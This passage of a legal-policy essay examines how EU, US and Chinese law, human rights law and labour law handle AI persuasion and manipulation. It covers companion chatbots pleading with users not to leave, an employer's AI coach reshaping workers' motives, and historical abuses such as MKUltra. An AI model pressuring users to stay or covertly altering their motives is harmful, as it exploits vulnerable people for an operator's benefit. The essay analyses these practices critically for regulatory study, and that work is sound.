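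Distortion is harder to show. Ten more minutes of chat looks like a minor influence, but ten minutes every night adds up to about 60 hours a year. An authority would need usage records to show this pattern, and some evidence that users stayed because of the pleading. A trial that randomly turned the pleas off for half of the users would provide that evidence.

The European Commission gives two contrasting examples of companion apps. It treats the first as significantly harmful because it makes users emotionally dependent, encourages behaviour resembling addiction and may lead to suicide. The second, which uses a humanlike character to keep users engaged without unhealthy attachment, remains lawful. An adult who sleeps badly and sees less of his friends because of a companion app falls somewhere between these examples.

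If the user is 14, the second ban fits much better. The Commission describes a system that simulates emotion, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it. The Commission also sets a lower threshold for significant harm when the victim is a child. The same plea could therefore be lawful when made to an adult but unlawful when made to a teenager.

Consumer law fills part of this gap. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm, only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. The Digital Services Act also bans manipulative interface designs, but only on online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, so an app that talks to one person in private may not be covered.

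### Fines, enforcement and the 2026 amendment

A company that breaks either AI Act ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans also apply to open-source systems. A fraudster can't claim the exception for purely personal use, because the European Commission says that criminal activity never counts as purely personal.

Enforcement began only on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office handles AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, which would include a small companion app built on another firm's model. Member states were due to name their authorities and contact points by August 2025,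 but the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It did not suspend or delay the existing bans, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms. It clarified the AI Office's powers and postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, most of them to December 2027. It also added bans, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

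The new bans don't concern persuasion, but their design is worth copying. A developer breaks them if its system can foreseeably and repeatably produce the forbidden material and the developer has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The case therefore depends on how the system behaves in tests and what precautions the developer took. A ban on apps pressuring users who try to leave could work the same way. Inspectors would say goodbye to the app many times and count how often it pressed them to stay. Manipulation is harder to recognise than a nude image, but inspectors could probably agree on what counts as pressure in a situation as narrow as a goodbye.

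Most companion apps face only light rules under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, found that most self-help chatbots fit none of the Act's high-risk categories, which require testing and oversight. Unless a chatbot is harmful enough to ban, qualifies as a medical device or reads emotions, the Act's main requirement is that users be told it is an AI. The Commission decided to monitor companions and addictive design rather than propose new bans. Most member states agreed that it was too early for new bans, since there was almost no experience of enforcement.

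### Freedom of thought and mental integrity

Human rights law focuses on the person's mind rather than the product. ODIHR sets out four attributes of freedom of thought that Ahmed Shaheed, then a UN special rapporteur, proposed in 2021: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may impermissibly alter their thoughts, and states must create conditions in which thought can be free. A state may restrict how people express a belief, for example to protect public safety, but it may not restrict thought itself.

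This absolute protection makes the right strong but hard to use. A court cannot excuse an interference by pointing to its benefits, so it has strong reason to define interference narrowly. Under a broad definition, a public health campaign that changed people's minds would violate the right. Courts have said little about what counts as interference. Human rights treaties also bind states rather than private parties, so a worker could not normally sue her employer under them. She would have to argue that the state had failed in its duty to protect her.

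The right to mental integrity is easier to apply. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects it alongside bodily integrity, and the European Court of Human Rights protects psychological integrity as part of private life. States can generally limit the right to private life if they have a good enough reason, so a court can weigh that right against other interests.

Sjors Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol, writing in 2025 about brain technology in criminal justice, consider when an interference is serious enough for the absolute protection to apply. As ODIHR summarises the criteria in this literature, a court would look at the severity of the mental effects, the method, how much control people keep over their thoughts afterwards, whether the victim was vulnerable, and imbalances of power. A prisoner forced to take a drug that alters his convictions would meet nearly all of these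 criteria, while a shopper who sees a clever advertisement would meet none. The criteria treat vulnerability as a matter of degree, so a court could consider a lonely adult's situation, which the AI Act's list leaves out. But a company could not easily predict the outcome, a drawback in a rule that carries large fines.

In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued for a human right to mental self-determination and a new crime of severe interference with another person's mind. They observed that criminal law protects bodies systematically but minds only in fragments. Breaking someone's finger is an assault, for example, while secretly altering their decisions may not be an offence. Their test for wrongful interference depends largely on how an influence affects the person. Influences that a person perceives and can think about, such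 as arguments, are mostly acceptable, while those that bypass the person's control, such as a drug slipped into a drink, are presumed wrong.

That test works well for drugs and implants but less well for conversation. People take in every claim an AI makes through ordinary reading or listening, yet the model in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues made claims far too fast for anyone to check. A court applying the test would have to ask whether the person had a realistic chance to think, as well as whether they read or heard the message. A criminal offence would also need a precise definition of "severe", because people must be able to know in advance what could send them to prison.

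### Brain technology

Legislators have recently paid more attention to devices that connect to the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law give special protection to brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets that record the brain's electrical activity. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, had bought a headset and objected that the company kept his data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to review the device.

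In 2024, the US states of Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2025. All four laws regulate who may collect, use or share the data, but none regulates changing what someone wants. The AI Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions also covers detecting emotions, not changing them. Chile's amendment is broader because its protection of "brain activity" could cover alteration, but the Emotiv case concerned only data.

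The emphasis on reading brain signals is partly justified, because headsets that record them are already on sale and whoever knows a person's fears can manipulate them better. But devices that alter the brain are on sale too. Cheong, in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*, describes a growing consumer market in brain stimulators that companies call "wellness products". Medical device rules cover whether such equipment is safe, not whether a buyer's employer should be able to choose the settings. Few laws govern deliberate changes to the brain, and one of them, the strict consent law for psychosurgery that a California court examined in *Aden v. Younger*, is decades old.

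Companies can also get around neural data laws by inferring mental states from other kinds of data. In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) imagines an employer who rejects an applicant because a score rates them as emotionally unstable. A neural data law may apply if the score comes from a wearable device that records brain signals, but California's definition of neural data expressly excludes the same score if software infers it from the applicant's old posts. Such inferences are often poor. In one study that Horiuchi cites, language models' estimates of personality from Facebook posts had an average correlation of only 0.29 with people's own reports.

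UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which isn't binding, avoids this problem by applying the same principles to any data that allows inferences about mental states. Horiuchi reports that it also asks states to address companies that make access to a service conditional on such data, or use it for targeted advertising without prior consent. Horiuchi goes further than the recommendation on changes to people's minds, and would presumptively prohibit "closed-loop" systems, which read a person's state and adjust their intervention in response, if they materially affect autonomy and the person has not consented. A chatbot that monitors someone's mood and adjusts how it pressures them works in a similar way, without acting directly on the brain.

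### Laws on companion chatbots

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human, repeat this at least every three hours during long conversations, and have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, which has applied since January 2026, has similar rules on disclosure and suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

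Neither law directly forbids an AI companion from pleading with a user at bedtime. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. A requirement to remind users that they are talking to an AI is easier to write into law and defend in court than a ban on emotional pressure. But the persuasion trials suggest that these reminders add little protection for someone who already knows the companion is an AI.

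China's internet regulator directly addressed companions' pleas to stay in draft rules published for comment in December 2025. The draft required companion services to provide an easy exit, not obstruct users who wanted to leave, and stop promptly when a user asked by button or keyword. It also barred companies from designing for psychological control or addiction, and required a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The draft is a better safeguard against manipulation than either American law. But it also required training data to reflect "core socialist values", which would secure the state's own influence over users.

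### The free-speech objection

American courts are deeply suspicious of laws that restrict speech for being persuasive. Vermont tried to stop drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that the fear that speech might persuade is no lawful reason to silence it. A ban on using personal profiles in AI persuasion would look very similar to Vermont's law. The principle is sensible, because a government that could restrict the most persuasive speech could use that power against its most persuasive critics.

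The argument that a program has no right to speak probably won't hold in general, because people have a right to receive information, and companies can argue that they speak through the systems they design. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida did decline, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The mother of a 14-year-old boy had sued after he became attached to a companion chatbot and killed himself. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on the case.

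Fraud law offers a firmer basis. The First Amendment does not protect lies told to get someone's money, so a state could punish whoever ran Kay. But a false statement is not unlawful merely because it is false, and the recruiter's chatbot told the lonely nurse nothing untrue. Cheong adopts the law professor Helen Norton's narrower idea of manipulation, which is covert influence that benefits the speaker. A law against this would protect listeners' own choices, which free speech is partly meant to serve. It would not help the worker, because the worker knows what the coach is for.

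Doctors and lawyers owe duties to the people they advise, and some scholars want similar duties for AI advisers. The Supreme Court made such duties harder to impose in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker First Amendment protection. States can still regulate professional conduct that involves speech, such as obtaining consent before surgery, but there is less conduct to regulate when a chatbot only talks.

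Older cases about selling offer more help. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), the Court allowed Ohio to discipline a lawyer who had sought business in person from two young accident victims, one of them in hospital. The state did not have to prove that he had harmed them, the Court reasoned, because a trained persuader was pressing distressed people in private, where there were usually no witnesses and abuse would be hard to prove. The same conditions apply when a chatbot sells to a grieving widow. But in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down a similar ban on in-person solicitation by accountants, whose business clients were less vulnerable, partly because Florida had no evidence of harm. A legislature that wants to restrict AI salesmanship should therefore name the vulnerable group and cite experimental evidence of harm. This argument covers only commercial speech,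 which gets less protection than political or religious speech.

Rules about how a product behaves are probably the safest. A requirement that a session end when the user presses "exit" applies whatever the companion was saying. A cap on reply speed could also be content-neutral, but the three-stage schedule would apply it only when an AI argues for its operator's aim, and a court might decide that this depends on content. The schedule's ban on one-to-one political campaigning would face the strictest review and would probably fail in the United States. American designers would have to replace it with disclosure rules or voluntary commitments.

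European law accepts restrictions on expression more readily, provided they are proportionate. The European Union defended its new ban on intimate images on the grounds that it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who did not consent, and requires only reasonable safeguards from developers. A ban on "undue persuasion" would lack such clear limits, which is another reason to write rules about goodbyes, false identities and hidden aims instead.

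### Slow change, proof and silence

The AI Act counts harm that builds up over time, but its manipulation ban still applies only if a person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made. Suppose a worker accepts an extra Saturday shift after six months with an AI coach. She would have refused it in January but accepted it in May. The Act does not specify which month's choice to use as the comparison. The Commission could settle this in its guidelines by adopting the rule for consent, which compares people with who they were before the first session. Older doctrines such as undue influence and coercive control already take account of pressure that builds up within a relationship, but they are hard to apply to a company's software.

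Proof is difficult even where the harm is plain. The European Commission excludes harm from outside causes that a provider could not reasonably foresee or control, and a company can nearly always find something else in a person's life to blame. Suppose that a trial finds unhealthy dependence in 3% of people who use a companion app and 2% of those who don't. The app then accounts for a third of the cases among its users:

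$$\frac{3 - 2}{3} \approx 33\%$$

Nobody can tell which third of the dependent users the app harmed. In a court that asks whether the app more likely than not caused a particular person's dependence, all of them could lose on these figures. If 5% of users were dependent, the share of cases caused by the app would be 60%, and all of them could win. A regulator has an easier task because it can act on the likely harm to users as a group, but it still needs the trial, and the company holds the data.

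Under the Act, authorities can open a case on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, including a victim's sister or a trade union. But outsiders rarely see the conversations. The European Commission has the same difficulty when it looks for gaps in the law. For its May review, it consulted member states and the public and searched records of past incidents. The main database it searched listed 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, drawn mostly from news coverage. News outlets report suicides and fake videos, but not a man's gradual loss of concern for his friends, particularly if he is content.

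Inspectors can partly make up for this by posing as customers. They can open a hundred accounts with a companion app, use them for a month and record what happens when they try to leave. They cannot do that with the overtime coach, which only the firm's own staff can use. A case against a system like the coach would probably have to start with someone who had seen its instructions, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers.

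## Protecting workers from employers

A worker may agree to use an AI coach because she wants it or only because she wants to keep her job, and her signature doesn't show which. She depends on the firm for her wages, so annoying a manager could hurt her far more than sitting through a few sessions. She can't quietly ignore the coach, because the software records who takes part. If her colleagues accept and then work longer hours, she also has to compete with them for promotion.

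Employers combined pressure with monitoring before they had AI. According to OnLabor's *Amazon.com Services LLC*, Amazon fought a union drive with compulsory meetings, held as often as every 45 minutes, six days a week. Managers escorted workers to the meetings and scanned their badges. The union still won the election in April 2022, so forcing workers to attend meetings does not always persuade them. But an AI coach could answer each worker's objections in private, which a speaker in a crowded room cannot do.

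The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, distrusts consent at work for similar reasons. Its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) treat an employee's consent to the use of their data as valid only in exceptional cases, when the employee faces no adverse consequences for either agreeing or refusing. In the EDPB's example, a film crew wants to record in an office, and staff who don't want to be filmed get equivalent desks elsewhere until filming ends.

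### An optional programme with a 10% bonus

Suppose a firm offers its 100 employees, who each earn £30,000, an AI programme that aims to make them more motivated. Joining is optional and brings a 10% bonus. The firm keeps its total pay bill constant, so it funds the bonuses by letting everyone's base pay slip, for instance by skipping pay rises. If a share *u* of the staff joins, base pay becomes

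$$\frac{£30{,}000}{1 + 0.1u}$$

| Uptake | Pay of those who join | Pay of those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £32,836 (up 9.5%) | £29,851 (down 0.5%) |
| 80% | £30,556 (up 1.9%) | £27,778 (down 7.4%) |

The offer has the same terms in both rows. At 5% uptake, the bonus is almost entirely a reward for joining, but at 80% it is mostly a penalty for refusing, and workers who join gain less than 2% for letting the firm influence their motives.

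Refusing also looks worse as more employees join. Suppose ten of the 100 employees are less committed than the rest, and none of the ten joins. They make up about 11% of refusers at 5% uptake (ten of 95), but half at 80% uptake (ten of 20). Even a manager with no grudge against refusers might then treat refusal as a warning sign, which gives the other ten refusers a reason to join even if they don't want to.

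A richer firm could pay the bonuses without holding back base pay, which would remove the first effect but not the second. The programme may change the priorities a worker would use to decide whether to leave it. Bonuses for night shifts may put similar pressure on people, but a worker who tires of nights can weigh the money against her evenings with the same priorities she had before.

The EDPB's standard would reject consent at both 5% and 80% uptake, because refusing always means losing the bonus. Horiuchi proposes a looser test for systems that infer mental states. Consent is invalid if refusal would predictably bring substantial disadvantage because the employer controls an important benefit and offers no equivalent alternative. A reviewer could reasonably accept consent at 5% uptake and reject it at 80%. Horiuchi wants institutions to repeat the assessment when people's dependence changes,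 so the firm would have to track uptake. The EDPB's standard is safer for changes of motive, since a test that rejects consent only at high uptake would not protect workers until the programme had changed most of them.

### Measuring a worker's state and changing it

Employers can already buy tools marketed as able to measure how workers feel. *欧盟拟立法限制AI处理员工脑数据，防范职场脑力监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, describes brain-reading implants and safety helmets that could, for example, warn a drowsy lorry driver. Experts and regulators fear that employers will bring the same technology into offices to track output. In Hungary, Budapest Bank used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of its customers and employees until the privacy regulator ordered it to stop. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) cites patents showing that Microsoft,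 Amazon, Nvidia and Meta are interested in data on workers' feelings, though companies patent many things they never sell.

The evidence that firms want to measure workers' emotions is much stronger than the evidence that these measurements are accurate. The AI Act's preamble warns that emotion recognition has limited reliability because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. A worker can still miss out on a promotion because of a wrong reading.

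AI can also change how people work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies they could ignore. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, and less experienced agents gained most. Terblanche and colleagues (2022) found that, over ten months, a chatbot coach helped students progress towards goals they had chosen themselves, about as well as human coaches did in a parallel trial. Neither study tested whether an employer can use AI to give staff a lasting motive they did not choose.

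Measuring workers' enthusiasm would make that easier, because a coach that detects a drop can try a different message the next morning and test whether it works better.

### European rules on emotions and brain data

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data. According to the European Commission, such data include faces, voices, typing rhythm and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The ban also protects job applicants, contractors and volunteers.

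The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the Commission reads both narrowly. The medical exception requires a certified medical device and does not include general checks for stress, burnout or depression. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer may measure stress or lack of concentration in someone who handles dangerous machines, but may not use the results to judge their performance. Fatigue counts as a physical state, so the ban does not apply to detecting it. A call centre may also use emotion recognition to train staff if the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's job.

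The Commission names motivation levels among the things employers may not measure in this way. But it says the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, because text is not biometric data. The overtime coach could therefore read a worker's typed replies, infer that she is losing enthusiasm and try to restore it. This would be lawful unless it broke the Act's general ban on manipulation, even though using a webcam just to measure her motivation would be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* adds that the Act leaves it unclear whether employers may infer intentions, for example by using software to detect from a worker's face during video calls that she plans to resign.

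Italy's privacy regulator has taken a broader view of text. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate two EU laws* (2026) describes its warning to Myndoor, whose software estimates stress from employees' chat messages. Workers chose whether to switch it on, and their employer could see only a weekly report on the whole workforce, covering at least ten users. The regulator found no proven breach and imposed no fine, but it warned that sending such reports to employers would probably be unlawful because some employers might work out who the users were. It cited the AI Act's ban and Italian employment law, which bars employers from collecting information irrelevant to the job.

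The regulator was concerned about individuals being identified, but even a report that identified nobody could help an employer change people's minds. For example, if average stress fell after one message from management and rose after another, the firm would know which message to repeat.

An employer may be allowed to use workers' data even when it cannot rely on their consent. Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent* reports a penalty against the accountancy firm PwC for relying on its staff's consent where that was inappropriate. But European privacy law offers other legal grounds for using data, and an employer may find one that does not require asking workers.

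*Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes leaked drafts of an EU Quality Jobs Act, due on 15 December 2026. The drafts would stop employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' abilities or monitor their mental activity. One draft would let national governments allow exceptions, such as tracking stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk jobs. The text could still change. Like the American state laws on neural data, the drafts cover reading brains but not altering them.

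### American rules on surveillance, meetings and medical enquiries

California's AB 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or to infer or predict emotions (Santiago, 2026, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*). Phoenix reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law's definition of such tools includes systems that collect workers' communications, so it appears to cover typed messages, which the European ban leaves out. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, but courts can also order a firm to stop and award punitive damages.

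American labour law comes closer to regulating persuasion. In 2024 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) ruled that employers may not force workers to attend meetings about unionisation under threat of discipline (NLRB, *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful*). Employers may still hold voluntary meetings if they tell workers the subject in advance, do not penalise absence, and keep no attendance records. A ban on attendance records would be valuable for AI coaching, because managers cannot punish people for refusing if they do not know who refused.

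The ruling may not survive. In May 2026, the NLRB's general counsel asked the board to overturn it, according to the law firm Benesch. California's law protecting workers from compulsory political and religious meetings is also in doubt. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, Judge Tallman (2026) held for a federal appeals court that the law probably violates the First Amendment because it singles out particular subjects. The court rejected the argument that the state may protect workers from such speech because they are a "captive audience". A law that protected workers who refuse one-to-one AI coaching on any subject would have a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge.

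The Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical enquiries by employers, who may require a medical examination of staff only if it is job-related and necessary for the business. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court applied the Act to a psychiatric test that a rental chain gave to employees seeking promotion. A headset that screened for depression might also count as an examination, but an AI coach that asked how ambitious someone felt probably would not.

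The Act also allows voluntary examinations as part of a workplace health programme, which raises the same question as the 10% bonus. In 2016 the agency that enforces the Act decided that a programme could be voluntary with an incentive worth up to 30% of the cost of an individual employee's health insurance. In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), a federal court found that the agency had not justified this figure, but did not say what incentive would be small enough. The court later struck the rule down.

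### Three safeguards compared

A flat ban on employer-sponsored changes to workers' motives would apply whether or not workers agreed, so pressure to say yes would no longer matter. But its scope is hard to set, because managers try to motivate people every day, and a hospital that teaches nurses to care about washing their hands is changing their motives. A workable ban would cover AI systems that aim to make lasting changes to what workers care about beyond doing the job safely and well, such as their families, politics or union. It would cover the overtime coach but not the hand-washing course. The 10% programme would be a borderline case, because "more motivated" could mean either more careful work or less interest in going home.

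Under a collective agreement, a union could see uptake across the whole firm, refuse any link between participation and pay, and set an end date. Horiuchi favours oversight by bodies such as works councils, because they can find patterns that no single complaint would reveal. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the coach may be designed to weaken support for one. A majority can also vote for terms that harm a minority. The vote should come before the programme starts, because if the firm in the example held it at 80% uptake, most voters would already have been through the programme. No agreement should remove an individual's right to refuse.

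Individual consent with protection against retaliation leaves the choice to the worker, including one who sincerely wants more drive. Retaliation is hard to prove, however. Suppose the firm promotes ten of its 100 employees, and none of the 20 who refused the programme is among them. If promotions had nothing to do with refusal, the probability of this result would be

$$\frac{\binom{80}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.10$$

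A firm that passed over every refuser could therefore plausibly blame chance.

Confidentiality protects workers better than a right to sue. Many firms already pay for confidential counselling through employee assistance programmes, and they could offer motivational coaching in the same way. An independent provider would run the coaching for a flat fee, without telling the firm who used it or how particular teams responded. The firm could not pay bonuses for taking part, because it would not know who had.

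The best arrangement is to ban employers only from changing workers' motives beyond the job, and to require collective agreement and confidential individual choice for everything else. Workers would still face some pressure to accept coaching, because if it made people more productive, those who declined it would fall behind even though their employer never learned why.

### Soldiers, pilots and addiction treatment

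Soldiers cannot resign at will, and armies openly try to change what recruits care about by building loyalty to the unit and willingness to face danger. Most of the rules above do not cover soldiers. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and California's law exempts some defence contractors' work.

The US Air Force has given amphetamines to pilots on long missions. The pilots signed consent forms, but according to the forms, a commander could find pilots unfit for the mission if they declined the drug. Amphetamines wear off, but a treatment that permanently reduced fear, or reluctance to kill, would still affect soldiers after they left the military. Enlisting is not consent to such a treatment, which should require the strictest grade of consent and the approval of a doctor outside the chain of command. American law already denies commanders one similar power, since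 only the president can waive the requirement that service members consent to an unapproved drug.

For airline pilots, the strongest argument for intervention is that passengers could die. That risk justifies an alarm that detects drowsiness, but not a drug or a coach that makes a pilot content to fly tired. The Commission's test for the safety exception is useful here because it requires an employer to first ask whether something less intrusive would achieve the same purpose. For a tired pilot, the less intrusive option would usually be more rest.

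Addiction treatment is a harder case because its purpose is to change a motive. US airlines, the pilots' union and the aviation regulator run a scheme called HIMS (Human Intervention Motivation Study), which helps pilots with alcohol problems return to work after treatment and monitoring. A pilot who refuses may never fly again, so his agreement would fail the EDPB's test. But if such treatment were banned, he would lose his career and perhaps his health.

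The pressure is easier to defend here than in the overtime case. The pilot's drinking endangers other people, treatment may help him regain control of his life, which he wants, and the airline does not decide alone. The airline should still limit its demands to conduct it can check, such as staying sober. It has no good reason to ask his therapist whether he has become more loyal to the company.

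## Protecting citizens from governments

Few people can leave their government as easily as a pilot who refuses treatment can leave an airline, even though the pilot may lose his career. A government can detain people, medicate them, decide what their children learn and block what they read. It also writes the safeguards against misuse of these powers, so it can exempt itself, and it can classify the evidence when officials break the rules. How well a prohibition protects people therefore depends on how likely someone outside the government is to discover a breach.

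### What the CIA did in MKUltra

From 1953 to 1964 the CIA ran a secret programme called MKUltra to look for ways to control human behaviour. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) describes 149 subprojects, which involved 86 universities and other institutions and covered subjects including drugs and hypnosis. CIA officers, who feared that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD, first looked for defences against such drugs but soon wanted to use them.

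At a federal prison for addicts in Kentucky, volunteers signed a general consent form, took hallucinogens and were rewarded with the drug they were addicted to. Elsewhere, undercover narcotics officers working for the CIA met strangers in bars, invited them to a safe house and secretly put LSD in their food or drink. No doctor was present, and some victims were ill for days.

In November 1953, CIA scientists put LSD in the after-dinner liqueur of Army colleagues at a retreat. One of them, Frank Olson, developed symptoms of paranoia and fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days later. The CIA's director sent critical letters to two of the officials responsible, but his deputy had someone tell them the letters were not reprimands. The agency went on secretly drugging strangers until 1963.

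The CIA had lawyers, doctors, auditors and an inspector general, but managers kept all of them away from the secret testing. The managers waived normal contracts, paid researchers through front foundations and kept no records of how they planned or approved the tests. In 1957 inspectors missed the drugging of strangers, and they found it only by accident in 1963. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence observed that the most sensitive projects had the weakest controls. Secrecy also made the work more dangerous. In 1959 Army planners, who apparently did not know how Olson had died, judged that LSD carried little risk of lasting harm. The Army later gave it to suspects under interrogation without their knowledge.

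The inspector general's objections stopped the secret testing. Richard Helms, then head of covert operations, pressed to resume it, citing Soviet advances, but conceded that "we have no answer to the moral issue". In 1973, as the CIA's director, he had the files destroyed. Some of the work had continued under another name, MKSEARCH, and the U.S. Senate's *Human Drug Testing by the CIA* (1977) reports that the agency destroyed those records too. Seven boxes of records survived because the budget office had stored them separately. An employee found them in 1977 while answering a freedom-of-information request. Investigators therefore learned much more about what the CIA had paid for than about what happened to the people it drugged.

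### Reforms after MKUltra

In 1976 President Ford restricted drug experiments by intelligence agencies. In a memo titled *Executive Order Restriction on Drug Experimentation* (1976), the CIA's lawyers asked senior officials what "if anything" the agency needed to do about the new rule. *Executive Order 12333* (1981) required intelligence agencies to follow the health department's guidelines and obtain informed consent for research on human subjects.

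These rules have two weaknesses. First, the final decision belongs to the CIA director, the position Helms held when he ordered the files destroyed. Common Dreams' *Amid Torture, Experts Say CIA's Other Crime Was Human Experimentation* (2015) reports that the CIA's own guidelines let the director "approve, modify, or disapprove" any proposal for human research, with help from an advisory board. Second, the order's rules cover research, so an agency that used a finished technique on a prisoner could argue that it was no longer doing research.

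MKUltra seems not to have found a reliable method of mind control. John Gittinger, a former CIA employee, told the senators that by the early 1960s he no longer believed in brainwashing by drugs or other exotic means. In his view, interrogators changed people by isolating them and keeping them under stress for a long time. This is only partly reassuring, because any government with a prison can isolate people and keep them under stress.

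### Re-education in Xinjiang

From about 2017, China held Uyghurs and members of other mainly Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang region for political re-education, in what it called vocational training centres. Outside estimates of the number held reach a million or more. The government said it was preventing terrorism and extremism. Under a 2017 directive that journalists published in 2019, staff were to prevent escapes, score inmates on their "ideological transformation" and hold them for at least a year.

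Software helped choose the inmates. According to a police bulletin from the same leak, a data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, for "education and training", and detained 706 on criminal grounds. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions were arbitrary and might amount to crimes against humanity, which China denies.

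Nobody knows how many inmates' loyalties really changed. Someone who must appear transformed to go home has a strong reason to pretend, and may have to keep pretending afterwards. Chinese captors also put American prisoners through political instruction during the Korean War, and only 21 of several thousand refused to return home. But a state that cannot tell conversion from pretence may keep everyone longer. An AI that talked to each inmate every day might get better at both changing people and detecting pretence.

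The CIA had to hide its MKUltra experiments because American courts, journalists and legislators could have stopped them. Xinjiang's authorities had no such opponents, and in 2018 they amended a regional regulation to authorise detention centres that were already full. The inmates needed a judge who could release them, lawyers who could visit, and outside observers who could talk to them in private. More internal rules would have done little to help them.

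### When American courts allow forced medication

Democracies also medicate some people against their will. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a policy under which a prison had forcibly given antipsychotic drugs to Walter Harper, an inmate with a serious mental illness and a long record of assaults. The Court held that a prison may forcibly medicate an inmate with a serious mental illness if he is a danger to himself or others and the drugs serve his medical interests.

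The prison could treat the inmate without a judge's approval, but a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official had to hear the case first. None of them could currently be treating him, and approval required a majority that included the psychiatrist. The inmate had at least 24 hours' notice, could question staff, had help from an independent adviser and could appeal. The prison also had to review the treatment periodically.

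The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) concerned a defendant whom the government wanted to medicate so that he could stand trial for fraud. He had refused antipsychotic drugs in a prison hospital. The Court set four conditions:

1. Important government interests are at stake, such as trying someone for a serious crime.
2. The drug is substantially likely to make the defendant fit for trial, and substantially unlikely to cause side effects that would make the trial unfair.
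3. Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve much the same result.
4. The drug is medically appropriate for the defendant.

The Christian Science Monitor's *To stand trial, defendants can be medicated by force* quotes Justice Breyer's remark that cases of forced medication to make a defendant fit for trial "may be rare". But if a court finds a defendant dangerous, it can allow forced medication on that ground without applying the four conditions.

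Suppose a prison wants to give a violent inmate an AI-designed drug that would make him care about other people's pain. The decision in Harper's case would not allow this if he had no mental illness. The justices limited their ruling to antipsychotic drugs, which most psychiatrists agreed were effective, and insisted that the prison use them only as treatment. A new drug would have no such record of effectiveness. The decision in Sell's case would give the prison even less support, because a defendant doesn't need better motives to understand his trial, and a drug that made him eager to please the prosecutor would make the trial unfair.

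Officials could redefine the motive as an illness. The policy in Harper's case counted as a mental disorder any emotional impairment that had a substantial adverse effect on a person's thinking or will, so a prison psychiatrist might say that a lack of sympathy qualifies. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia". The U.S. Supreme Court applied a lenient test, asking only whether the policy was reasonably related to a legitimate prison interest, and trusted doctors' professional ethics to prevent abuse. It did not rule on Harper's free-speech claim, so a future prisoner could still argue, as in *Kaimowitz*, that the First Amendment protects the ability to form ideas.

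Neither decision covers conversation. If an inmate in solitary confinement had nobody to talk to except an AI counsellor, the prison could use it to try to change his motives without injecting him with anything. A legislature should therefore regulate the purpose of forced treatment as well as the method. The law could allow treatment that aims to restore an ill person's ability to reason, but never treatment that aims to choose their loyalties, beliefs or character. A judge should approve any forced treatment beforehand, with evidence from a doctor the prison does not employ.

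### Early release in exchange for treatment

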